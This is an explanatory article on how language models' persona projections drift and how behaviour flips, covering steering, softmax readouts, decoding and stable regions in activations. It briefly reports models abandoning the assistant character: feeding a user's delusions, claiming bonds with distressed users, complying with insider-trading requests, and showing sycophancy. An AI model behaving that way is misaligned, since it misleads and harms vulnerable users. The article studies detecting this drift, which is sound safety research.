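# Continuous activation drift and sudden behavioral flips in language models

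## What is being measured: activations, projections and behavior

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants built on such models usually keep a steady character that is helpful, polite and open about being an AI. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) documented conversations in which open models slipped out of this character and came to claim a special bond with a distressed user or to feed a user's delusions. To catch this early, researchers measure the model's internal state as it runs, reduce it to one number that tracks the character, and plot that number against the turns of the conversation.

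In a single conversation, the plotted projection of a model's activations may decline gradually while its replies change suddenly. A gradual decline can also come from averaging many conversations that each flipped suddenly at a different point. Telling these cases apart requires knowing exactly what each number measures.

### From tokens to text

Language models read and write in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, called the context, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It first computes a raw score, or logit, for each token. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by their total. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the context "So long and thanks for". With the vocabulary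 cut down to four words, the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax gives "all" a probability of 3.32 / 7.49, or 0.44, and the other three 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

A decoding rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same context always yields the same text. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so it picks "all" about 44% of the time and "the" about 33%. Chat systems mostly sample, often after dividing the scores by a number called the temperature. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding.

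After the chosen token is added to the context, the network computes a new distribution for the next position. A run is one response or one conversation sampled this way. Two runs from the same prompt can diverge at any token, and their contexts differ from then on, so a single early draw can affect everything that follows.

### Activations and the residual stream

Between the context and the scores lies a stack of layers; Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the textbook's chapter on transformers (the usual architecture for language models), put the number at 12 to 96 or more. For each token the network keeps a running list of numbers, a vector. The original transformer of 2017 used 512 numbers per token, and the models that Lu and colleagues studied use several thousand. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. The running vector is the residual stream,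 a way of looking at transformers that the textbook credits to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), simplified, the update at each layer is:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feedforward output

Attention brings in a weighted sum of information from earlier tokens, which is how something the user wrote ten turns ago reaches the token the model is processing now. The feedforward part uses only the current token's vector. After the last layer, the network rescales the vector and multiplies it by a matrix to produce one score for each token in the vocabulary.

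An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. The same context always gives the same activations, apart from small rounding differences, and sampling a token is the only random step. The readout is everything downstream that turns an activation into behavior (the later layers, the token probabilities and the choice of token).

### Persona directions, projections and steering

To compute a persona direction, researchers have the model write responses that show a trait and responses that don't, average the activations within each group, and subtract one average from the other. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated version that starts from a plain-language description of a trait such as evil or sycophancy. Lu and colleagues computed their "Assistant Axis" in a similar way, as the difference between the model's default Assistant and the average of many role-played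 characters.

The methods differ in which tokens they use and how they select pairs. Both of those projects average over every token of a response, according to *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026). *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses only the last token of each text, from 200 matched sentence pairs per trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses a second language model to rate each response from 0 to 100, and keeps only pairs in which the positive response scored at least 50 and the negative one scored below 50.

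Suppose a model's activations have three numbers instead of thousands. Two responses with the trait have activations (4, 2, 1) and (2, 4, 3), which average to (3, 3, 2). Two responses without it have (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1), which average to (1, 1, 1). The difference between the averages is (2, 2, 1). Dividing it by its length, √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3, gives the unit direction *u* = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3).

A projection is the dot product of an activation with the unit direction, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A new activation of (3, 0, 3) projects to 3 × 2/3 + 0 × 2/3 + 3 × 1/3 = 3. The average of the trait group projects to 4.67 and the average of the other group to 1.67, so the new response's projection is slightly below the midpoint of 3.17.

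The activations (0, 3, 3) and (1, 1, 5) also project to exactly 3, although they differ in every coordinate. A projection discards all variation at right angles to the direction, which in a real model is most of the variation. Even the "persona space" that Lu and colleagues built, which has several dimensions, accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations on ordinary chat responses. They also think that probably no single straight line captures the Assistant persona properly.

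Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs. Adding 3*u* to (3, 0, 3) gives (5, 2, 4), and the projection rises from 3 to 6. Subtracting lowers the projection. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, presents subtraction as a possible remedy for traits that further training accidentally introduced. In their steering experiments, Lu and colleagues added the vector at one middle layer, at every token.

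Steering tests whether a direction in the activations has a causal effect on behavior. When Anthropic's researchers steered a model along the "evil" direction, its replies included talk of unethical acts, which would not be expected if the projection merely accompanied the trait. In *PERSONA* (2026), increasing the steering coefficient from 0 to 2 along a "nervous" direction raised the judged nervousness of the replies by 83.8 points. It also raised their judged carelessness, a trait whose direction overlaps with the nervous one, by 15.4 points. These results are good evidence that the direction affects behavior, but they don't show whether the change between the two coefficients was gradual or sudden. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations, so the projection at the steered layer rises in exact proportion to the coefficient, but the trait scores of the replies may not.

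### Four quantities, each smooth or abrupt

Studies of persona drift report four different things, and a smooth curve in one of them implies little about the others.

Each token in a run has its own projection, but researchers often average the projections over a reply and plot one point per turn. If a 200-token reply has a projection of 4 for its first half and 1 for its second, the turn average is 2.5, a value that no token had. On the plot, the abrupt drop in mid-reply looks like the midpoint of a gradual decline.

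The probability of the next token is a separate quantity. In the textbook example, if the score of "all" drops from 1.2 to 0.85 and the other scores stay the same, the probability of "all" falls from 0.44 to 0.36, while that of "the" rises to 0.38. Few people would notice this change under sampling, but greedy decoding would switch from always producing "all" to always producing "the".

The behavior of a single run is scored by a judge, usually another language model with written instructions. The judge that Lu and colleagues used to label responses as harmful agreed with a human evaluator on 91.6% of 200 samples, so such labels are decent but not exact. Converting scores into labels can also create an apparent jump. If the scale runs from 0 to 100 and the cutoff is 50, replies that score 49 and 51 may read almost the same but get different labels. Some behaviors do come in distinct kinds,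 though, and it is hard to say what a reply halfway between them would be. When Lu and colleagues told the model Qwen 3 32B to act as a debugger and asked its name, it answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When steered away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience.

Most headline figures show an average over many runs. For each of four subject areas, Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns, averaged the activations at each turn position across conversations, and projected the result. Because projection is linear, this gives the same line as projecting each conversation's activations first and then averaging. Later points on the line include only the conversations that lasted that long (at least ten), so the line can also move because the set of conversations has changed.

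Fitting a curve to the data also smooths it. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) studies models that play the user instead of the assistant. It finds that a projection for the user role declines over the course of a conversation, based on measurements in 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages. The plot shows each message as a dot and fits a quadratic curve to the dots. Because a quadratic is smooth, the curve cannot show a sudden drop even if the projection had one.

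Rates of behavior are averages too. In one conversation in *The Assistant Axis*, an opening prompt cast Qwen as a broker of insider-trading information, and Qwen complied with a series of unethical requests. Several harmless how-to questions then brought the projection back into the Assistant's usual range. After that, Qwen refused the next harmful request, for help with a fake passport, in half of the repeated runs. This rate describes the set of runs, not the degree of refusal in any single reply.

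### Five explanations for one curve

Five explanations can connect these quantities:

- *Graded change*: the internal variable and the behavior both change gradually within each run.
- *Steep response*: each value of a continuous internal variable goes with one level of behavior, but most of the change in behavior falls in a narrow range of that variable.
- *Bistability*: two states are stable under the same conditions, so history decides which one holds, and the switch happens at a different point on the way out than on the way back (hysteresis).
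- *Persona mixture*: each run is in one of a few distinct personas, and only the proportions change.
- *Persona belief*: a continuous internal variable encodes the probability that the model gives to each distinct persona.

Persona mixture and persona belief both presuppose that the model has distinct characters available. This idea is central to the theory in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026).

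An average over several runs can't show whether each run drifted gradually or flipped suddenly. In a hypothetical conversation, a user asks for help with a spreadsheet, then asks whether the assistant ever gets tired of spreadsheets, what it does in the evenings, and where it grew up, and finally insists that there must be a person on the other end. A researcher replays these five messages in four separate runs and records the projection at each turn on a direction where 4 means the usual assistant and 0 means a human character with a life story. The average over the four runs is 4 at the first turn, then 3, 2, 1 and 0.

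| Explanation | Projection in the single runs | Replies in the single runs |
|---|---|---|
| Graded change | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 in every run | Slightly more human in tone at each turn |
| Steep response | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 in every run | The usual assistant at turns 1 and 2, the human character at turns 4 and 5, and either one at turn 3 |
| Persona belief | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 in every run | Each reply wholly one character or the other; the human character appears in none of the runs at turn 1, then in about one, two and three of them, and in all four at turn 5 |
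| Persona mixture | 4 until the run switches, then 0; one run switches at each of turns 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Flip at the same turn as the projection |
| Bistability | The same as for persona mixture | The same, but going back to spreadsheets does not restore the assistant at the point where it was lost |

The four runs average to the same straight line in every row. Plotting them separately would distinguish the slopes from the steps, but graded change, steep response and persona belief would still have identical projections, so only the replies could tell those three apart. At turn 2, steep response predicts the usual assistant in all four runs, while persona belief predicts a human character in about one of them. Four runs are far too few to detect that difference reliably. Bistability and persona mixture are even harder to separate, because bistability may be the reason the mixture exists.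 To find out, the researcher would have to steer the conversation back to spreadsheets and record where each run returns.

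## How a steady change in projection gives an S-shaped change in behavior

The probability of a behavior must stay between 0 and 1, while a projection can keep rising, so a plot of probability against projection has to bend somewhere. Even if the activations drift at a constant rate, softmax alone can keep the probability nearly constant for a long stretch, change it within a short one, and then keep it nearly constant again.

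### The logistic readout

Suppose a model is about to answer Yes or No, and an unwanted persona would answer Yes. The model computes each logit as a weighted sum of the entries of its final vector, plus a constant (*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, 2026). The gap between the Yes and No logits is therefore also a weighted sum plus a constant, so it changes steadily if the final vector moves steadily in one direction.

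With only two options, softmax gives Yes a probability of *p* = 1/(1 + exp(−gap)). Solving for the gap gives log(*p*/(1−*p*)), which is the log-odds of Yes. So if the gap is a straight-line function of the projection *z*, the log-odds are *az* + *b*, and

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*az* + *b*)))

This is the logistic function. Each unit of projection adds the slope *a* to the log-odds, and *b* is the log-odds at a projection of zero. The two answers are equally likely at *z* = −*b*/*a*.

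The table takes *a* = 4 and *b* = −8, with a higher projection meaning more of the unwanted persona.

| Projection *z* | Log-odds | Probability of a bad reply | Reply under greedy decoding | Chance of at least one bad reply in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | 0.0003 | Good | 0.01 |
| 1 | −4 | 0.02 | Good | 0.30 |
| 1.5 | −2 | 0.12 | Good | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | Tie | Over 0.99 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 0.88 | Bad | Over 0.99 |
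| 3 | 4 | 0.98 | Bad | Over 0.99 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.9997 | Bad | Over 0.99 |

Increasing *z* from 0 to 1 raises the probability of a bad reply by less than 2 percentage points. The same increase from 1.5 to 2.5 raises it by 76 points. The slope of the curve is *a* × *p* × (1 − *p*), which is 1 at the midpoint, *z* = 2, and about 0.07 at *z* = 1. A small increase in *z* therefore has about 14 times as much effect at the midpoint as at *z* = 1, although nothing special happens to the activations there.

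To go from 10% to 90%, the log-odds have to rise from −2.2 to 2.2, which takes 4.4/*a* units of projection, or 1.1 units here. Whether that is sudden depends on how far the projection moves in total. If it drifts from 0 to 4 at 0.2 per turn, most of the change in behavior happens within five or six of the 20 turns. With *a* = 1 and *b* = −2, the midpoint is still at 2, but the probability rises from 0.12 to 0.88 over all 20 turns, and few readers would call that a flip. The same formula can therefore produce a gradual or a steep change, depending on the slope. A claim that behavior changed steeply needs to be supported by both the slope and the range of the projection.

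*RAPTOR* (2026) uses the formula in reverse to choose a steering strength. It subtracts the current log-odds from the log-odds of the target probability, then divides by the slope. From *z* = 1 in the table, reaching 50% takes (0 + 4)/4 = 1 unit of steering, and reaching 90% takes 1.55. In *RAPTOR* the log-odds come from a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect a concept in the activations. The log-odds of a linear probe follow a straight line by construction, but for behavior this is an assumption, because researchers usually measure and steer at a middle layer, and later layers can make the response steeper or flatter.

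### Greedy decoding and repeated sampling

Greedy decoding replaces the curve with a step. In the table, it gives a good reply at every projection below 2 and a bad one at every projection above 2. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) describes greedy decoding as the limit of sampling as the temperature goes to zero. In the logistic formula, the log-odds at a temperature of *T* become (*az* + *b*)/*T*, so lowering the temperature leaves the midpoint unchanged but shrinks the distance from 10% to 90%, which is 4.4*T*/*a*. In the example, that distance is 1.1 units at a temperature of 1, 0.55 at 0.5 and 0.11 at 0.1.

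Researchers often set the temperature to zero to make their results repeatable. At that setting, behavior flips abruptly in every conversation, like the earlier switch from "all" to "the", however shallow the underlying curve is. A sudden flip under greedy decoding is therefore not evidence of a steep response. Researchers could measure the slope by reading the logits directly or sampling many replies at each turn.

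In practice, rounding errors can blur the step slightly. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) lists a fixed numerical environment among the conditions under which greedy decoding is deterministic, but that environment can change unnoticed. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the same prompt can yield different tokens depending on how many other prompts the computer processes in the same batch, because the rounding changes. The tokens that flipped had a median gap of only 0.125 between the top two logits, which in the table's example corresponds to a projection within about 0.03 of the threshold. *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts the typical gap in math and code at 1 to 3 logits, so rounding errors should matter mainly for a model that is already close to a tie.

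The last column of the table shows a different distortion. It gives the chance of an alarm if a safety team draws 20 independent replies at each turn and records whether any of them is bad. That chance, 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰, passes one half at *z* = 1.16, where a single reply is bad only about 3% of the time. The team would therefore date the onset of the problem to *z* = 1.16, while a colleague who checks greedy replies would date it to *z* = 2, and both would be correct for what they measured.

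Sampling can also hide a change in probability. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, point out that the tokens tied to a concept can become more probable while remaining too rare to appear in samples. They estimated how often a concept appears from 384 replies at each steering strength (32 for each of 12 prompts). At *z* = 0 in the table, 384 replies would usually contain no bad ones, even if the probability doubled.

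In an experiment on sycophancy, two kinds of steering lowered a model's average log-odds by similar amounts but had very different effects on how often it preferred to agree with the user. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, gave models philosophical questions in which the user states an opinion and one of two answers agrees with it. They recorded the log-odds of the agreeing answer and the share of questions on which the model preferred it. For Qwen 3 32B, the average log-odds were 3.00 before steering, and the share was 84%. Steering toward a "judge" role lowered the log-odds by 1.70 and the share by 4.4 percentage points. Steering toward a "skeptic" role lowered the log-odds by 1.82 and the share by 18.1 points. The model's preference on a question changes only if the log-odds for that question cross zero. The change in the share therefore depends on how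 many questions start near zero and how far those questions move, neither of which can be worked out from the average.

### Adding up examples and steering

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (first released November 2025, revised March 2026) is the most direct test of the logistic account for personas. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues pushed models toward a persona in two ways at once and measured how the two pushes combine.

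They used five sets of 1,000 questions, each asking whether a statement is something the model would say. Three sets cover the "dark triad" of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism. The other two cover moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The answer that fits the persona is Yes for half of the statements and No for the other half, so a model that learned to always say Yes would score 50%.

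The first push was in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its context without any change to its weights. Before the test question, the researchers placed up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered as the persona would. The second push was steering at one middle layer, at 33 strengths from −10 to 10. At each strength, they tried 25 different numbers of examples and averaged over 100 random sequences for each number. They read the probability of the persona's answer from the logits for Yes and No, which avoids the distortions of sampling. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B, and they repeated the experiment on Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

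Their theory treats the model as weighing two hypotheses, that the persona is present and that it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the persona are the log-odds before any evidence plus a term for the evidence in the context. Steering changes the first part by an amount proportional to its strength *m*. Examples add to the second part, but each new one adds less than the one before, and so the total grows as a power of the number of examples *N* that is below 1. Together these give

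log-odds = *am* + *b* + *γN*^(1−*α*)

where *a*, *b*, *γ* and *α* are constants fitted for each model and question set. (An earlier equation in the paper, for examples alone, has the sign reversed, which conflicts with this final formula.) The persona becomes the likelier of the two at the crossover point *N*\*, where the log-odds are zero:

*N*\* = [−(*am* + *b*)/*γ*]^(1/(1−*α*))

For example, with *a* = 2, *b* = −6, *γ* = 1 and *α* = 0.5, the log-odds are 2*m* − 6 + √*N*. The crossover comes at (6 − 2*m*)² examples, which is 64 with steering of −1, 36 with no steering and 16 with steering of 1. The table gives the probability of the persona's answer.

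| Examples *N* | *m* = −1 | *m* = 0 | *m* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.998 |

Every step to the right adds 2 to the log-odds. With no examples, going from *m* = −1 to *m* = 1 leaves the persona's answer very unlikely. After 36 examples, the same change raises its probability from 12% to 88%. A safety check that steers a model in an empty context could therefore miss an effect that becomes large once the conversation has moved some way toward the persona.

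The formula predicted the data closely. Bigelow and colleagues fitted its four constants with some steering strengths left out, then predicted the results for those strengths. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with Llama's actual behavior, and the correlation for the crossover points was 0.97. These two correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen, and both were 0.97 for Gemma. The larger Llama-3.1-70B also had a correlation of 0.98, although it took up the personas after only a few examples. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that models already show readily, such as openness.

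These correlations support the additive account, but they are weaker evidence for the exact shape of the curve than they may seem. Much of the data lies on a plateau near a probability of 1, which is why the researchers reweighted their fit. Any S-shaped curve with its midpoint in the right place would correlate well with such data. The researchers also held out strengths in blocks of three neighbors, mostly 0.1 apart, so the model usually interpolated across a small gap between fitted strengths. I would put more weight on the crossover result, because it concerns where the curve rises, and a good fit on the plateaus can't make up for an error there.

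### A crossover, not a phase transition

Bigelow and colleagues call the line of crossover points a "phase boundary" and warn that behavior might change suddenly and dramatically once a model passes it. The term has a stricter meaning in physics. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarizes the two standard types of phase transition. In a first-order transition, the quantity that describes the system changes discontinuously, and two distinct phases can coexist. In a continuous transition, the quantity grows smoothly from zero past a critical point, where its fluctuations diverge.

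A logistic curve with a finite slope does neither. It is smooth everywhere, and the crossover is the point where two answers are equally likely. In the unsteered column of the worked case, the probability climbs from 10% at about 14 examples to 90% at about 67, and no single example adds much more than 2 percentage points. A real model with a larger *γ* would change faster, but its curve would still be smooth.

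The formula also gives exactly one probability for each combination of steering and examples, so it rules out hysteresis by assumption. The experiment could not test this, because the researchers built a fresh context for every measurement, filled it with examples that all fit the persona, and never led a model into a persona and back out again. Their results fit both a steep response and persona belief, which the researchers prefer, because the same equation holds whether the variable tracks the strength of a trait or the probability of a persona.

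### Curves fitted to averages

The smooth curves in this literature mostly describe groups of prompts. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to averages over 100 sequences of examples, and note that it fits these averages better than it fits the raw data. They compare this to findings in psychology that a crowd can behave optimally even when its individual members do not.

The average of several curves can be shallower than any one of them. For example, if two prompts both have a slope of 4, with midpoints at *z* = 1 and *z* = 3, each goes from 10% to 90% within 1.1 units of projection, but their average takes 2.7. In the extreme case, every prompt flips all at once and only the average is smooth, as with the replayed spreadsheet conversations in the previous section.

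That extreme case occurs in practice. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, steered six models, both in ordinary chat and as agents that use tools over several steps. Pinto used greedy decoding on about 200 prompts per condition and scored each reply 0 or 1, so a single prompt contributes either 0 or 1 at any given strength. The S-shaped curves that Pinto fitted are smooth only because different prompts switch at different strengths.

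Pinto's main finding is that the midpoint changes with the setting. Llama-3.1-8B needed a strength of 4.8 to reach half its full response in chat and 5.9 as an agent. Qwen2.5-7B's midpoint fell from 33.0 in chat to 20.6 as an agent when the aim was to induce a behavior. The fitted plateaus at high strength hardly differed between the two settings. As a result, a comparison of the settings at a single strength depends heavily on which strength is chosen. For that Qwen condition, the effect was 10 times as large in the agent setting as in chat at one strength and 0.8 times as large at another. If the same holds for drift, the same projection value may accompany safe replies in one kind of conversation and bad replies in another, and a fixed alarm threshold would be wrong for at least one of them.

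The exact form of the curve is less certain than the shift. Pinto compared five S-shaped formulas, and the logistic formula fit best in only one of five conditions. Depending on the formula, the estimated shift between chat and agent varied by up to a factor of three, but its direction stayed the same.

On some prompts, the slope *a* from a group average doesn't describe the model's behavior at all. Earlier studies found that steering does little on some prompts and backfires on others. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built on this work using 36 sets of two-choice questions with Llama 2 7B Chat, and found that steering worked more reliably for behaviors whose positive and negative examples were well separated along the steering direction. Braun's explanation is that a single straight direction approximates some behaviors poorly. In *Probabilistic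 Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at standard strengths. Extreme strengths shifted nearly all of them, but often made the text incoherent or off-topic.

### Where the straight line ends

The linear relation between steering and log-odds holds only over a limited range of steering strengths. For Llama-3.1-8B, Bigelow and colleagues found that this range was about −3 to 3 for the dark-triad personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. Outside this range the effect weakened, and at large strengths the probability of the persona's answer returned to 0.5, even after many examples. The logistic formula instead predicts that the probability keeps getting closer to 1.

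Part of the reason is that the model rescales the final vector to a standard size, so a very large addition crowds out everything else. With the three-number activations from the previous section, adding 300 times the unit direction (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) to (3, 0, 3) gives (203, 200, 103), which is (0.67, 0.66, 0.34) after division by its length. Starting from (0, 3, 3) instead gives (0.66, 0.67, 0.34). The vectors for the two contexts are now nearly identical, and both are close to the steering direction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that in a standard transformer, the logits likewise approach fixed values that don't depend on the prompt as the steering strength grows. The log-odds therefore level off, even though the projection at the steered layer keeps rising in proportion to the strength.

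For moderate strengths, the researchers used a simplified model in which each concept is a separate group of tokens. In this model, the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve, but the probabilities of most individual tokens rise, peak and then fall as a few other tokens take over. Tests on eleven language models showed the same rise and fall, and the curves for whole concepts were mostly S-shaped. Not all were. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B toward "evil", for example, the score rose early, dipped and then rose again, because the judge had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter prompt for the judge removed most of the early rise.

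Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, give a formula for the whole range. They found that log-odds first change in a straight line, then bend, and finally flatten. Their explanation is that strong steering pushes activations out of the region that the model learned to process, so that later layers decode them less reliably. They multiply the linear term by a factor *D*(*m*) that is 1 near the usual region and shrinks with distance from it:

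log-odds = (*αm* + *β*) × *D*(*m*) + *c*

In this formula *α* is the slope of the linear part. With *α* = 4, *β* = −8, *c* = 0 and *D*(*m*) = 1/(1 + *m*²/4), the probability is 0.0003 at *m* = 0 and 0.50 at *m* = 2. It peaks at 0.84 near *m* = 5, then falls to 0.67 at *m* = 20 and 0.54 at *m* = 100. These made-up constants reproduce the return to chance that Bigelow and colleagues saw. On real data, the formula explained more than 95% of the variation in most settings. But it has nine adjustable constants when it covers both directions of steering, and a curve that flexible would fit many smooth shapes, so the good fit is weak evidence for the explanation in terms of a usual region.

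Xu and colleagues also tracked the total probability of the two answers they were comparing, and it dropped as steering grew stronger. Any measurement based on two options can miss this drop, because the log-odds of Yes against No can look orderly even when both answers have become improbable and the model would produce gibberish. Kelkar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure this total. They found that random directions lowered Qwen's sycophancy log-odds by 0.76 on average, so part of the effect they saw on that model may come from disturbing its activations in any direction.

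Fitting an S-curve to data that includes a breakdown in the model's output can give a badly wrong midpoint. In one of Pinto's conditions, with OLMo-2-7B as an agent, the response climbed to 0.995 at a strength of 30, then fell to about zero at 43 as the output lost coherence. The curve fitted the fall instead of the rise and put the midpoint at 37. That midpoint implied that the agent setting needed 20 more units of steering than chat, while the point where the raw data first crossed one half implied about 4 fewer. Pinto excluded the condition from the main results. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports other shapes. Two of its five traits grew stronger up to a sharp cliff, and steering toward two others only suppressed the model's usual behavior. The fifth, eagerness to use tools, got worse at middle strengths, then settled into a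 different kind of output at high ones. The paper calls this a phase transition, but a dip followed by a rise doesn't establish that two states are stable under the same conditions.

When a model has more than two options, its behavior can skip an intermediate option or pass through it. Suppose a model can answer as the usual assistant, as a slightly more personal assistant, or as a human character, with logits of 0, 2*z* − 5 and 4*z* − 8, all linear in *z*. At *z* = 2, the usual assistant and the human character tie, while the intermediate option has a probability of only 0.16. The intermediate option is never the most likely at any projection, so greedy decoding would jump directly from the usual assistant to the human character. If the intermediate option's logit were 2*z* − 2 instead, it would be the most likely option between *z* = 1 and *z* = 3, and the change would come in two stages.

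In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) observed jumps of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven answers lie around a loop. When the researchers moved the activation in a straight line from one day to another, probability jumped between days that are not neighbors, but when they moved it along the loop, probability passed through the days in order. In a related study, *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had a model rate six emotions after each sentence of a story. Linear probes on the activations predicted the ratings well, and the ratings traced smooth paths over the story.

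Steering along a fixed direction and drifting through a conversation may therefore follow different paths between the same two points. The slope *a* measured by steering applies to the straight path. If a conversation follows a curved path, equal steps in projection may not change the log-odds by equal amounts, and researchers have to measure the slope again from conversations.

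## How later layers create sharp boundaries

The layers after the one where researchers measure a projection can bend the straight-line relation that the logistic readout assumes. If these layers shrink some differences between activations and enlarge others, a steady movement at the measured layer can leave the final activation almost unchanged for a long stretch and then change it within a short one. Researchers call the parts of activation space where little changes stable regions, plateaus or basins, and the narrow zones between them boundaries or barriers.

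### How small distortions add up

In a toy model, let *t* be a position on the straight line between two activations, with A at *t* = 0 and B at *t* = 1. Suppose each layer moves an activation along this line according to

new *t* = *t*² / (*t*² + (1 − *t*)²)

This rule squares the odds *t*/(1 − *t*), so anything below one half moves toward A and anything above it moves toward B.

| Starting position | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 4 layers |
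|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each layer stretches distances by at most a factor of 2, at the midpoint, but four in a row stretch them there by a factor of 16. After four layers, the gap between 0.45 and 0.55 grows from 0.10 to 0.92, while the gap between 0.20 and 0.40 shrinks from 0.20 to less than 0.002.

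Suppose that without the four layers, the log-odds of a bad reply rise in a straight line from −8 at A to 8 at B, as in the logistic example. The probability then goes from 10% to 90% over 27% of the path. With the layers, it makes the same rise over 1.8% of the path. The log-odds then have two flat stretches with a jump between them, which the logistic formula alone can't produce.

Like the logistic formula, the toy model gives one output for each input, so it produces a steep response without hysteresis. In papers that describe stable regions as "attractors", the attraction happens from layer to layer while the model processes one token. Bistability in a conversation would need something that carries over from token to token.

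### Moving from one prompt to another

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, gave the first systematic account of these regions. They ran a model on two prompts and recorded the activations A and B at the last token, after the first layer. Then they ran the model on the first prompt again, but replaced A with

A + *α*(B − A)

for 50 evenly spaced values of *α* from 0 to 1. At *α* = 0.25, for example, the replacement lies a quarter of the way from A to B. If F(X) is the activation after the last layer when the researchers insert X, the output distance is

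*d*(*α*) = ‖F(A) − F(A + *α*(B − A))‖

where the double bars mean the length of a vector. Dividing by *d*(1) makes every curve run from 0 to 1. A straight line means that the later layers pass the change on evenly. The researchers measured this distance before the network converts the last activation into logits, so softmax can't be the cause of a jump.

Janiak and colleagues first tried six handpicked pairs of prompts on Qwen2-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model. One pair consisted of "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" at the end. The model's top predictions for the next word were "quiet" and "a", respectively. For this pair and two others the researchers considered dissimilar, the curve was flat, jumped, then flattened again. The gap between the logits of the two top predictions followed a similar shape, so the model's predictions jump too. For three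 similar pairs, such as sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was close to a straight line. The researchers concluded that similar prompts probably share a region and dissimilar ones don't.

The similarity judgments are debatable, though. They classed "to call her" and "to call him" as dissimilar, but "pages of" and "pages in" as similar. The first pair does lead to different predictions ("mom" and a period), which suggests that the regions match the predicted next token more closely than meaning.

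The larger test used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books and five models from the Qwen2 and OLMo families, with up to 7 billion parameters. Larger models had steeper curves. The curves were nearly straight in models with random weights and steepened over training, with OLMo-1B leveling off earlier than OLMo-7B. Models therefore learn the boundaries during training rather than getting them from the architecture alone. In maps of flat slices through activation space, a smooth gradient of outputs before training turned into patches of nearly constant output with sharp borders.

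The patches where the output stays nearly constant are much larger than the pieces created by the network's on-off switches. Between two prompts, hundreds or thousands of these switches in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign, but the output usually jumped only once.

Janiak and colleagues also sorted pairs by the steepest slope of their curves, where a straight line has a slope of 1. Pairs with a maximum slope below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, and pairs above 10 ended in different ones. One of the low-slope pairs matches a line about scattering people "among the heathen, and" with another biblical passage that also ends in "and". After a single layer, an activation probably still reflects mainly which token it belongs to. The result therefore shows that the regions separate tokens, but it is weak evidence that they separate ideas.

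The early layer also matters because persona projections come from deeper in the network. Inserting the activations after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B instead produced smoother curves that still had a clear jump. Results were similar in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

Their main curves show medians over pairs, which can hide differences in where individual pairs jump. If three pairs jump at *α* = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, their mean rises in three steps, but their median jumps once, at 0.5. The maximum slopes are better evidence of sharpness because the researchers computed them for each pair before taking the median.

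### Which parts of the network do it

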